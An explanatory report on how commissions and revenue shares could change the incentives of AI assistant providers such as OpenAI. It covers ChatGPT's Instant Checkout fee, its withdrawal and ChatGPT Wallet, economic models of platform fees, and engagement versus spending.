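# How taking a share of downstream revenue changes the incentives of AI assistant providers

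## What a share of downstream revenue is, and what assistant providers charge today

An assistant provider is a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot or agent for the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Google with Gemini. Most of these companies' income comes from subscriptions, advertising and charges for computing. Some have also sought a share of downstream revenue, which is a percentage of what others earn from products they build on an assistant, sell through it or make with it. Each of these products is a downstream product, and whoever makes and sells it is its developer, whether that is a software company or a pottery shop.

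App stores and online marketplaces have long taken such percentages. Assistant providers have proposed, tried and withdrawn them more often than they have collected them. As a result, nearly all the evidence on how a percentage changes a platform's behavior comes from app stores, and it may or may not apply to a chatbot that guides users through a purchase.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose someone in the United States asks ChatGPT, in the first days of March 2026, to suggest a present for a friend who likes ceramics. The results include a $100 vase from a small shop that uses Shopify, whose software runs online stores for millions of merchants. The shop has signed up for Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI launched in September 2025 to let people buy without leaving the chat.

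OpenAI's launch announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), describes what happens next. The user taps "Buy" and confirms the address and card. ChatGPT sends the order to the shop's own system with a payment token, which stands in for the card and works only for that shop and that amount. The shop accepts the order, charges the card through its payment processor and packs the vase. The shop also remains the merchant of record, which means it takes the payment and handles returns, so a customer whose vase arrives broken contacts the shop rather than OpenAI.

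The customer pays $100, and OpenAI adds no charge to that. In-chat checkout required Shopify's own processor, Shopify Payments, which commonly takes 2.9% plus 30 cents according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, or $3.20 on this sale. OpenAI's fee for Shopify merchants was 4%, or $4. The shop keeps $92.80, from which it pays for clay, wages, postage and Shopify's other charges.

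OpenAI's $4 fee depends on the price of the vase, not on the shop's profit. If the vase costs $70 to make and send, the fee cuts the shop's margin by about 15%, from $26.80 to $22.80. The fee also depends on where the customer pays. If a customer reads ChatGPT's suggestion but buys the vase on the shop's own website, the shop pays $3.20 in processing and OpenAI gets nothing.

### Commissions, royalties and payment by result

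The $4 is a commission, a percentage that a platform keeps of each sale made through it. People often confuse commissions with two other arrangements, because in all three the provider earns more when its customers do well.

A royalty is a percentage of sales that a seller owes for having used a technology to make a product, wherever the product is sold. If the potter had worked out the glaze pattern with ChatGPT, under terms that gave OpenAI a percentage of sales of products with such designs, the shop would owe that percentage on every vase with that pattern, including those it sells for cash at a market.

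Under outcome-based pricing, the customer owes a fee only when the AI completes an agreed task. The shop might pay a dollar for each emailed complaint that an AI agent resolves, and nothing for those the agent hands to a person. The fee is the same whether the complaint concerns a $20 mug or a $2,000 dinner set, so it follows the customer's revenue only loosely. OpenAI has suggested both royalties and outcome-based pricing as future sources of income.

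The arrangements differ a good deal in what the provider needs to know. A commission requires a record of purchases in the provider's own checkout, which it already has. A royalty requires some view of the seller's books, and outcome-based pricing requires an agreement on what counts as a resolved complaint.

The older ways of charging do not vary with the customer's success, or do so only incidentally. A usage fee is charged for each unit of computing or text processed, so if the shop uses a model to write a thousand product descriptions, it owes the same amount whether or not a single vase sells. A subscription is a flat monthly sum. With advertising, the seller usually pays when people see or click on a listing, and bears the risk that they don't buy. Affiliate fees are a borderline case. A website's owner earns a percentage for referring a buyer who then pays elsewhere, and so has much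 the same interest in the sale as if the website ran the checkout.

In the autumn of 2025, three companies funded roughly the same service in three of these ways. According to Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout*, OpenAI charged merchants a fee on sales, Google let merchants list products for free and covered the cost from advertising, and the AI search company Perplexity limited its "Buy With Pro" checkout to paying subscribers. An assistant can therefore sell things without its provider charging a commission.

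### OpenAI's promises, fees and withdrawals

Under OpenAI's first plan for sharing revenue, the company would have paid developers instead of taking a share of their revenue. In January 2024 it opened the GPT Store, a directory of customized versions of ChatGPT that outside developers had built, and promised to pay developers in the United States according to how much people used their versions. Payment depended on use because the store had no sales to take a percentage of. That March, OpenAI began testing these payments with a small group of developers, but no general program is known to have followed.

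In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. *OpenAI Dev Day*, by patmcguinness, lists Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow as launch partners and reports that developers would be able to earn money through the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI built this open standard with the payments company Stripe to pass orders from an assistant to a shop.

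Two months later, OpenAI opened a directory of apps and began taking submissions from any developer. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), an app could link out to the developer's own website or native app to complete a purchase, but only for physical goods. A link-out takes the purchase outside the platform's payment system, so the platform has no payment from which to deduct a commission. For digital goods, the category on which Apple built its 30% commission, OpenAI said only that it was exploring options.

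Instant Checkout was the one place where OpenAI had announced a commission. At launch, OpenAI called the charge "a small fee" on completed purchases and gave no number. Etsy sellers were the first to take part, and Etsy told them they would pay no fee "at this time", according to Shopifreaks' *Everything We Know About OpenAI's launch of Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*. In January 2026, The Information cited a Shopify spokesperson as saying that Shopify merchants would pay OpenAI 4% on top of what they already paid Shopify, as reported in PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

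Chris Jones, a payments consultant at PSE Consulting, thought the 4% fee was moderate. He told Choudhary (2026), in *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee*, that it was about what small American merchants already pay to process cards. That is true, but merchants would pay this fee on top of their card fees. Max Sinclair of Azoma.ai compared the 4% with Amazon's referral fees of 8–15% and told ChannelX (2026) that it was "a bargain".

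OpenAI can have collected very little from the 4% fee. AI CERTs' *ChatGPT Shopify Sales*, citing Shopify's documentation, said that these sales began after January 30 and that the fee applied only after a 30-day free trial. If those dates are right, no Shopify merchant owed OpenAI anything before March 1. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. It also had few merchants to bill. On March 3, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, counting Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT.

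Accounts differ on why the feature failed. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, blamed errors in the process and a fee that merchants saw as too expensive. TechRound quoted Finkelstein, who was selling the service, as saying that Shopify was waiting for the AI companies to open up access and that thousands more merchants would be live within weeks. A person familiar with the project told The Information that users were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

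The best number available supports the third account. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower when shoppers checked out inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website. This is one retailer's figure, and the two groups of shoppers may have wanted different things. But shoppers did not pay the fee, so it cannot easily explain the gap. The fee may well have kept merchants from signing up, so both problems could have been real.

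The shoppers' behavior is the more awkward of the two for a company that hopes to earn its money from commissions. ChannelX cited Adobe data suggesting that shoppers who arrive from AI tools are around 30% more likely to buy than others. Together with Walmart's experience, this suggests that ChatGPT helped people choose products but was bad at getting them to pay in the chat. OpenAI charged only for purchases completed in ChatGPT, so a merchant could benefit from the recommendation, complete the sale on its own website and owe OpenAI nothing.

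OpenAI told Modern Retail (2026) that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps". Apps in ChatGPT can technically take payments, but Forrester observed that spring that most merchants with an app appear to send customers to their own sites to check out. On March 24, Shopify made its merchants' products discoverable in ChatGPT by default. Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT* quotes the company as promising "no transaction fees beyond standard processing rates", which brought the shop's fees on the $100 vase back down to $3.20.

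### New places to sell, without a commission so far

OpenAI has since built several more payment arrangements around ChatGPT. In June 2026, Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in the chatbot, potentially letting an agent buy from any merchant that takes Visa cards. Ortutay and Sweet reported that the two companies did not disclose their financial terms or what merchants and customers would pay.

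At its developer conference on September 29, OpenAI returned to the idea of running other companies' software inside ChatGPT. Shipper (2026) describes the announcements in *Vibe Check*. Plugin extensions are full apps inside ChatGPT, which users can find through a directory or through automatic recommendations during conversations. Subscribers can also use the allowance included in their Plus or Pro plans inside other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners, and "Sign in with ChatGPT" carries their account over to those apps. A Marketplace lets eligible enterprise customers buy approved partner software with part of the money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI.

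As far as is publicly known, OpenAI attached no commission or revenue split to any of these. The Marketplace deserves the most attention because when a customer spends $10,000 of its commitment on a partner's software, that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI either gives up that income to offer a richer catalog or keeps part of it. The extensions raise a similar question on a much larger scale, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) offers developers an audience of 1.2 billion people a week.

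The most recent change is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, make purchases, and is at first available only to adult Pro subscribers with US cards. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. When the agent has found something to buy, the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token that stands in for the card. OpenAI expects users to eventually let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits they set.

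OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "for now", Constantin wrote, citing CNBC. According to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), CNBC also reported that they could eventually become a new source of revenue, but gave no rate or timetable. Shops had to join Instant Checkout and accept a fee, whereas Wallet pays through the systems that businesses already have (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), so an agent can buy from a shop that has no commission agreement with OpenAI. To earn a percentage, OpenAI would have to sign such agreements, get part of what the card networks and banks already charge, or bill its users.

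Sellers can also refuse purchases by AI agents. United Airlines said that week that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, even though in February it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI.

### What the other providers charge

OpenAI is the only assistant provider publicly reported to take a commission on sales made in a chat. When its 4% fee became known in January 2026, Choudhary noted that selling through Gemini or Copilot remained free "for now". That spring, Google still charged nothing extra, and Copilot had a working checkout inside the chat, according to The Keyword. The table lists charges to the seller, excluding ordinary card processing.

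| Provider and service | Date | Charge to the seller | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Instant Checkout for Etsy sellers | September 2025 | None "at this time" | Shopifreaks |
| OpenAI, Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants | January to March 2026 | 4% of the sale, reportedly after a 30-day free trial | PYMNTS; AI CERTs |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT referral to a Shopify merchant's own site | From March 2026 | None | Pasilobus |
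| OpenAI, Visa payments in ChatGPT | June 2026 | Undisclosed | Ortutay and Sweet |
| OpenAI, plugin extensions and Marketplace | September 2026 | No commission publicly known | |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Wallet | November 2026 | None "for now" | Constantin |
| Google, AI Mode and Gemini | Spring 2026 | None | The Keyword |
| Microsoft, Copilot | January 2026 | None "for now" | Choudhary |
| Perplexity, Buy With Pro | Autumn 2025 | No rate publicly known; open to paying subscribers only | Forrester |
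| Amazon, marketplace as a whole | January 2026 | 8–15% referral fee; no separate rate publicly known for sales through its assistant | ChannelX |
| Anthropic and Meta | December 2026 | No rate publicly known for comparable sales | |

The zero fees are weak evidence of what these companies will charge later. A platform that still needs merchants has good reason not to charge them, and news reports have described both OpenAI's terms and its rivals' as applying "for now". Amazon's fee shows what a marketplace can charge once sellers depend on it, but Amazon runs the store where the customer pays, and no assistant provider has yet persuaded many people to pay inside a chat.

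A $4 commission on a vase is small, but a few percent of everything that a billion people buy with an assistant's help would be a large income, and the prospect of it might change how a company runs its assistant. The company might want different things from users. Engagement, which is how often, how long and how intensively people use a product, is distinct from how much they spend and how much the product benefits them, and a commission could pull a provider toward any of the three. The company might also change its gatekeeping, including which products it lets reach users, on what terms, and how it treats a shop that takes the recommendation and then collects the payment on its own website. A commission also raises questions about responsibility. If the vase's glaze contains lead, how far does a company that kept 4% of the price have to answer for it, and would that commission have made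 it any more careful about letting the shop in?

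## The claim that a revenue share aligns provider and developer

Supporters argue that a revenue share gives a provider and its developers the same goal. A provider that charges usage fees earns money even if no one ever pays for a developer's app. If it took a percentage of the app's sales instead, it would earn nothing until someone paid for the app.

*Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) makes this case for AI in detail. A provider would give developers free access to its models and keep perhaps 20–30% of what their apps earn. It would collect this share through a payment system that every app would have to use. Of six ways to charge developers, the paper gives revenue sharing the top score for "alignment of interests", with subscriptions in the middle and usage fees at the bottom. The scores are the author's judgments, and the proposal is, by the paper's own account,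 still theoretical.

The argument has four steps:

1. The provider earns money only when the developer does.
2. So the provider wants the developer to succeed.
3. So the provider will invest in the developer's success, for example by improving its models and offering support.
4. So users get better products.

Each of these is true only under certain conditions.

### Revenue is not profit

The provider's commission depends on revenue, but developers care about profit, and a change that raises revenue can lower profit. Suppose the pottery shop sells ten $100 vases a month through an assistant that charges 4%, and each vase costs $70 to make and send. Ignoring card fees, the shop pays $40 in commission and keeps $260 in profit. If it cut the price to $80 and sold sixteen vases, its revenue would rise from $1,000 to $1,280 and the provider's commission to $51.20, but the shop's profit would fall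 by more than half, to $108.80.

In *Platform governance*, Teh (2022) works out when this conflict arises. If sellers can supply one more unit at little cost, their revenue and profit are nearly the same, and a platform that takes a percentage wants roughly what they want. As the cost per unit rises, the platform cares more about sales volume, because it shares the sellers' revenue but not their costs. A commission therefore aligns a provider more closely with sellers whose cost per unit is low, such as software companies, than with those whose cost per unit is high, such as potters.

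A developer can also earn money while the provider gets nothing. Rochet and Tirole (2005) point out in *Two-Sided Markets* that a buyer and a supplier may meet through a platform, trade there once and then bypass it, or report a lower price than they agreed. A provider paid by commission therefore wants the developer's sales to go through its own checkout, which is one reason platforms try to control where customers pay.

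### The model behind the claim

Tchuente Mondjo supports the argument with a small mathematical model. A developer chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into an app. Revenue and the number of requests to the provider's models both equal *e*. Effort costs the developer *e*²/2, so each further improvement is harder than the last. The provider keeps a share α of the revenue and pays *c* to serve each request.

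The developer's profit is (1 − α)*e* − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = 1 − α. A developer who keeps 70% of the revenue therefore puts in an effort of 0.7. The provider earns α − *c* on each unit of effort, so its total profit is (1 − α)(α − *c*), which is highest when α = (1 + *c*)/2.

If *c* is 0.2, the provider spends 20 cents on computing for every dollar the app earns, and its best commission is 60%. The table compares that rate with the two ends of the range the paper proposes.

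| Commission | Developer's effort | Provider's profit | Developer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.245 | 0.315 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Joint profit is highest when the developer's effort is 0.8, which requires a 20% commission that only covers the provider's costs. A provider that is free to choose its commission takes 60%, which halves the developer's effort and reduces joint profit by a quarter. The provider would like the developer to earn more, but it makes more profit by taking a larger share of lower revenue.

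A usage fee of 60 cents per request would give the same result as a 60% revenue share. Each request brings in a dollar, so the developer's bill, the effort and both profits would be the same. The example therefore cannot show that sharing revenue is better than charging for use. The paper compares the two, but it assumes that a usage fee only covers the provider's costs. At that price the developer would earn 0.32, four times as much as under the 60% revenue share.

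Both companies could do better with a flat fee. Suppose the provider charged 20 cents per request, enough to cover its costs, plus a subscription of 0.2. The developer would put in an effort of 0.8 and keep 0.12 after paying the subscription, compared with 0.08 under the 60% commission. The provider would earn 0.2 instead of 0.16. But the developer would owe the subscription even if the app failed, and Tchuente Mondjo's proposal is mainly meant to spare developers that kind of bill.

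The paper also contradicts itself about costs. Its formula implies that the best commission rises with the cost of computing, *c*, from 60% when *c* is 0.2 to 70% when *c* is 0.4. But it then says that in a more general version of the model the best commission is larger when *c* is low, and that this confirms the earlier intuition. The formula is right, and the same result holds in the general version as long as a higher commission reduces usage. A provider with higher computing costs loses less when usage falls, so it has more reason to charge a high commission.

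### Where a revenue share and a usage fee differ

The two fees have different effects when some products earn more per request than others. Suppose two apps each cost a provider $4 per 1,000 requests. One, a homework helper that students chat with for hours, earns $10 per 1,000 requests. The other drafts leases for property managers and earns $100.

With a usage fee of $6, the provider makes $2 on each app and has no reason to prefer either. With free access and a 30% share, it receives $3 from the homework helper and loses $1 after costs, while it receives $30 from the lease app and makes $26. It would then be better off without the homework helper, or any other app that earns less than about $13 per 1,000 requests, however much users learn from it. The provider might slow such apps down, limit their access or stop promoting them. The share gives it a reason to help developers whose products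 earn a lot per request.

The share does give the provider better reasons to improve its service. If the lease app needed half as many requests to do the same work, the provider's profit would fall from $2 to $1 under the usage fee but rise from $26 to $28 under the share. And if a better model let the app earn $120 instead of $100 from the same number of requests, the provider would earn another $6 under the share but nothing extra under the usage fee.

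However, free access gives the developer a reason to make wasteful requests. Suppose the lease app could earn one more dollar by using another 1,000 requests to run its drafts through the model repeatedly. The developer would gain 70 cents, while the provider would receive 30 cents and spend $4. The developer would never do this under the usage fee, but it would benefit from doing so under the share. Tchuente Mondjo's model excludes this kind of waste by assuming that revenue and requests always rise together.

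The provider, meanwhile, may be tempted to use too little computing or too much, depending on how customers pay. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies a company that sells AI answers and shares the revenue with the cloud company that runs the computers. If customers pay a fixed price, extra computing costs the cloud company money and brings in no extra revenue. If they pay for the text that the model generates, including text they never see, extra computing makes the bill larger. The cloud company gets a share of that bill, so it may prefer more computing than the answers are worth.

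Feng and Stiller had several models attempt 106 programming tasks, either once or eight times each, and then calculated which number of attempts the companies would choose. For one version of the Qwen3.8 model, with revenue split equally, they would choose one attempt under the fixed price and eight under the metered price. In one run, the extra attempts gave customers 19 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones. The calculation assumes that customers buy either way, whereas a real provider that skimped would lose some of them. Still, an assistant provider that pays for the computing and takes a share of an app's monthly subscriptions would be in much the same position as the cloud company.

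### Whether the provider will invest

Tchuente Mondjo's model leaves out the provider's own investment, so it cannot show that a revenue share would lead a provider to improve anything. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) offers better support for the claim. In its model, a provider builds a general-purpose AI system and a developer adapts it to a particular field. Before either invests, they agree on how to split the revenue. Each can then pay to improve the product, and better performance brings in more revenue.

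Laufer and colleagues find that each side may gain by giving some revenue away. In the version of their model where costs rise with the square of the improvement, suppose a given improvement costs the provider twice as much as it costs the developer. A provider that could dictate the terms would take only two-thirds of the revenue, because a developer with no share would do no work. The provider would earn 0.33 in the model's units, compared with 0.25 if it took everything. If the improvement instead costs the developer twice as much, a developer that could dictate the terms would give the provider a third of the revenue so that it has a reason to invest.

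But a split also weakens each company's incentive, since each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only part of the return. In the example where the provider takes two-thirds, the two companies together bring the product's performance to 0.67. A single company that did both jobs and kept all the revenue would bring it to 1.5.

When a result depends on work by both parties, and neither can write a contract that specifies exactly what the other must do, economists call the situation double-sided moral hazard. *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts* (Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine, 1995) shows that a simple fixed percentage can be the best contract here, and that adjusting it for each partner may add little. This could justify a revenue share where a developer's sales depend heavily on things like the quality of the provider's model. It is a weaker argument for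 a fee on payment processing, because that service is much easier to specify in a contract.

The size of the share matters too. At 4%, an improvement that benefits only the pottery shop must bring in more than $25 of sales for every dollar the provider spends on it. At 30%, the figure is about $3.33. A small commission therefore gives a provider little reason to help a particular developer, while a large one discourages the developer. Improvements that help everyone are more attractive because the provider can collect a small share of the gains from thousands of products, so it usually has more reason to improve its model than to answer one developer's support request.

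### Reasons to help developers without taking a share

A provider may want developers to succeed even if it takes no share of their revenue. An assistant that connects shoppers with shops needs both groups, and each group finds it more useful when the other is larger. Rochet and Tirole call a market two-sided if the number of transactions depends on how a platform divides its charges between the two groups, not only on the total.

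Whether the provider bills the pottery shop or the customer makes little difference if the shop can raise its price in the chat by $4. The choice matters when the platform forbids different prices or when adjusting them is too much trouble. It also matters for fixed charges, such as a yearly membership, because the people who pay them usually cannot pass them on to the other side.

A platform can benefit from developers' success without taking a share of their revenue. Makers of video game consoles charged game developers a royalty on each copy sold. Rochet and Tirole note that Microsoft instead charged users for Windows and took no fee on each use or sale of an application. Microsoft still had good reason to want successful applications, because they helped sell Windows. OpenAI's plugins may similarly persuade more people to pay for ChatGPT. The alignment argument for a commission therefore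 depends on how much it would add to a motive the provider already has.

### Whether users gain

A provider with a 30% share of an app's revenue benefits whenever that revenue rises. Revenue may rise because the app has become more useful, but also because the developer has raised the price, made it harder to cancel or lost a competitor.

A percentage fee best aligns a platform with its sellers when their costs per unit are low. Teh finds that the platform is then particularly likely to profit from weaker competition among sellers, and to admit and show fewer of them than would be best for buyers and sellers together. An assistant that showed users two lease-drafting apps instead of ten might let both charge more. The provider, which receives 30% of the price, would be well aligned with the developers, but users would pay more.

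Teh's model has only one platform. An assistant provider with strong rivals would have to worry that users who found only expensive apps in ChatGPT would switch to Gemini. This risk should limit the problem, though less so for people who have years of conversations and several connected accounts with one assistant.

### Shared risk and no upfront cost

The best argument for a revenue share is that it helps developers who cannot afford to fail. Suppose ten people each build an app and use 100,000 requests while testing it and looking for customers. At $6 per 1,000 requests, each owes the provider $600. Nine apps earn nothing and one earns $20,000.

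The provider collects $6,000 in usage fees, spends $4,000 on computing and makes a $2,000 profit. If it instead offered free access and took a 30% share of revenue, it would collect the same $6,000, all from the successful developer, and make the same profit. The nine who failed would owe nothing. The share works like insurance that the successful developer pays for after succeeding. A large company can bear nine failures more easily than a student can bear one. Tchuente Mondjo argues that this would matter most for developers in poor countries, who may have good ideas for local health or farming apps but no money to test them.

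This insurance is hard to run if developers can choose whether to join. To limit the provider's risk, Tchuente Mondjo suggests letting them pick between a share and a usage fee. But a developer who expected to earn $20,000 would pick the usage fee and pay $600 instead of $6,000. If the other nine chose the share, the provider would make $200 on the successful app and lose $3,600 on the rest. Developers cannot predict their success that well, but they could start with the share and switch once their app took off. To prevent this, a provider would have to hold them to their first choice for some time.

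A provider can also remove the upfront cost more simply, by giving new developers free credits or letting them delay paying their usage bills until they have customers. Tchuente Mondjo objects that free allowances are often too small for apps with a lot of traffic, but that is as much a reason to make the allowances larger as to take a share of revenue.

### Why platforms charge percentages

Percentage fees also have an explanation that does not depend on alignment. Amazon and Visa charge percentages even though an expensive sale costs them little more to handle than a cheap one. Wang and Wright (2016), in *Ad-valorem platform fees, indirect taxes and efficient price discrimination*, argue that the two companies do this because the goods they handle vary widely in value. A flat fee of $4 is 20% of the price of a $20 mug but only 0.2% of the price of a $2,000 dinner set, so it would drive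 away mug buyers while collecting very little from dinner set buyers. A 4% fee takes 80 cents from the mug sale and $80 from the dinner set sale.

In Wang and Wright's model, sellers of the same good compete fiercely on price, and buyers' willingness to pay rises in proportion to the good's cost. If handling a sale costs the platform nothing, charging the same percentage on every good earns it as much as learning each good's cost and value and setting separate fees. If each sale costs the platform something, the best fee is a fixed amount plus a percentage, at least for a broad family of demand curves. Amazon's fee for books at the time, $1.35 plus 15%, had this form.

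Every use of an AI model costs money, so this reasoning favors a charge for use plus a modest percentage of revenue over free access plus a large percentage. In the example of the two apps, a provider that charged $4 per 1,000 requests and 5% of revenue would make 50 cents on the homework helper and $5 on the lease app. It would still prefer the lease app, but it would no longer lose money on the homework helper. However, developers would again have to pay before they had any customers.

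Wang and Wright (2017), in *Should Platforms be Allowed to Charge Ad Valorem Fees?*, find that society is generally better off with percentage fees than with a ban on them, including in versions of their model fitted to data from Amazon and Visa. This finding supports charging a percentage, but not any particular rate. In their earlier paper, the percentage that is best for society while covering the platform's fixed costs is lower than the one that maximizes the platform's profit. They favor percentage fees because such fees raise money with less harm to trade, but a platform could charge an efficient percentage and still treat its developers badly.

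### What each type of fee rewards

A revenue share should be compared with other ways of charging, which create conflicts of their own. Usage fees, for example, tempt providers to pad their answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways a dishonest provider could lengthen the output it bills for. All five substantially raised the billable amount and left the answers about as useful as before. The experiments don't show that any provider has done this.

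Subscriptions have the opposite fault, because each answer costs the provider money but brings in no extra revenue. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) warns that this can lead providers to settle for lower quality. It cites a possible example in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which got worse at complex tasks after Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. Those changes also saved users time, so they are weak evidence of a profit motive. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen prefer payment for results, which gives the provider a reason to do the work well, but they caution that judging the results can be expensive and unreliable.

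Teh groups advertising with the fees that reward high transaction volume. The table compares it with the other four, assuming the provider pays for computing.

| Type of fee | What raises the provider's profit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fee | More requests and longer answers | Padded answers and unnecessary computing |
| Subscription | More subscribers, and less computing for each | Cheaper, lower-quality answers |
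| Advertising | More people seeing or clicking on ads | Attention to volume over how well a product suits the buyer |
| Commission | More revenue through the provider's checkout, and less computing per dollar | Neglect of useful products that earn little per request, and weaker price competition |
| Outcome-based pricing | More completed tasks, at less cost per task | A preference for easy tasks, and disputes over what counts as completed |

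## Engagement: whether a commission rewards time, spending or benefit

Ana, Ben and Carla use the same Spanish app. Ana chats with it for two hours every evening on the free plan, mostly for company. Ben pays $60 a month for premium lessons and rarely opens them. Carla pays for the same lessons, practices for ten minutes a day, learns enough in one summer to take a job in Madrid, and cancels.

Ana spends the most time in the app, Ben spends the most money, and Carla benefits the most. Strictly speaking, only Ana is highly engaged, though people often use "engagement" to mean any of the three. The distinction matters because a provider can base its fee on time or spending, but it is much harder to base one on benefit.

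### What each fee rewards

If advertisers pay for views, Ana is the best customer, since every extra half hour is another chance to show an ad. If the app charges a flat subscription, Ben is the best customer because he pays every month and uses almost no computing. The only risk is that he will notice and cancel. An assistant provider that takes 30% of the app's sales also does best with Ben, who brings in $18 a month, while Ana brings in nothing and may cost the provider money to serve. Carla benefits most from the app, but her payments end with the summer. The provider gains from that benefit only if she tells her friends or comes back to learn Portuguese.

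The incentive a commission creates also depends on what the developer sells. If the app sells monthly plans, the provider gains from renewals, and if it sells virtual coins, the provider gains when people buy more of them. Judging a commission that rewards spending therefore requires knowing what people are spending on and whether anything stops them from spending more than they meant to.

### ChatGPT's ads are becoming more like commissions

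Advertising is the obvious comparison because OpenAI already earns far more from it than it can have earned from commissions. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, at first to American adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the ads are clearly labeled and appear below the conversation, and OpenAI keeps them out of chats about health, mental health and politics.

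ChatGPT ads had 20,000 advertisers in late August and have since passed 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that this figure projects recent revenue over a full year and followed a spike on Cyber Monday. Still, to earn $3 billion a year from a 4% commission, OpenAI would need people to buy $75 billion of goods through its checkout.

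The usual complaint about advertising, that it makes companies want people's attention, applies less to OpenAI's ads than to television commercials. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns now either pay per click or have the system aim for a result, such as a purchase. With a pay-per-click ad, OpenAI may earn a good deal from someone who asks one question about running shoes and clicks, but nothing from someone who discusses philosophy for three hours without clicking.

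Advertising can also take a larger share of the sale than a commission would. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose ads returned three times their cost over 28 days. If that means $3 of sales for each $1 of ads, as it usually does, the retailer spent about $33 on advertising for every $100 of sales. OpenAI's commission on the same sales would have been $4. OpenAI presumably chose a successful advertiser for this single example, so others may have paid even more per dollar of sales.

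Time still matters for an ad-funded assistant, because a longer conversation has more places for ads. OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects the ads while another writes the replies. This separation may protect the content of an answer, but it doesn't limit how often ChatGPT ends a reply by offering to do more, which could help ad sales whoever the advertiser is.

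### Paying developers for use

Some platforms have tried to reward developers directly for engagement, usually because there were few sales to share. For example, under its Developer Rewards program, Amazon itself paid the developers of the top-performing skills, the small voice apps that run on its voice assistant, Alexa.

*Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Abdi, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 30 people who built voice apps. One said that Amazon's rewards for use of their skills (Alexa apps) had once brought in "nearly 30 grand a month" and later perhaps a thousand, even though people were using the skills much more. A developer on commission earns more by selling more, unless the platform changes the rate. This developer's rewards depended on how much Amazon chose to pay for use.

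Charging customers was not an easy alternative. The same developer said that about two-thirds of users dropped out when asked to connect the skill, and that two-thirds of the rest gave up during payment. Only about one in nine of the users who had said they wanted to buy completed the purchase. Another participant described a man who had worked on Alexa games for four or five years and was making "dozens of dollars a month".

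The payments OpenAI promised developers in the GPT Store would also have depended on use. A custom version of ChatGPT that answered a tax question in one message might have earned less than one that took twenty, depending on how OpenAI measured use. A commission avoids this particular problem because the developer receives 70% of what users spend, and a longer conversation doesn't by itself increase that amount.

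### Three apps

Commissions may be healthier than advertising because users have to decide to spend money, but can lose time without deciding to. This argument is stronger for some products than for others.

If a tutoring app charges $20 a month and the provider keeps $6, the provider earns $18 from a student who masters algebra in three months and $54 from one who takes nine. Advertising also rewards slow teaching, because a student who takes longer may see more ads. But parents who pay every month have more reason to ask whether the lessons are working than parents whose children use a free app. If the developer sells the whole course for $60, the provider gets $18 however long it takes, and its best hope of earning more is that the student does well and a sibling signs up. For this app, the commission looks better than advertising, and a one-time price looks better than a monthly one.

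A companion chatbot, which people talk to as a friend or partner, is a harder case. Suppose that chatting is free and the developer sells extras such as voice messages and virtual gifts. Advertising would reward long conversations, which is already worrying when the user is lonely, but the number of hours in a day limits how much ads can earn from one person. If someone chatted for four hours a day and saw an ad every ten minutes, at one cent each, the ads would bring in $7.20 a month. If the same person spent $200 a month on extras, a 30% commission would bring the provider $60.

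The commission gives both companies a reason to turn affection into purchases. An hour of chat that leads to no sale earns them nothing, and they still have to pay for the computing. The developer might therefore learn to offer a paid gift just after an argument, or to charge for the most affectionate replies. The user still decides whether to buy, but in circumstances that the seller has arranged. Advertising may well be less harmful than a commission here.

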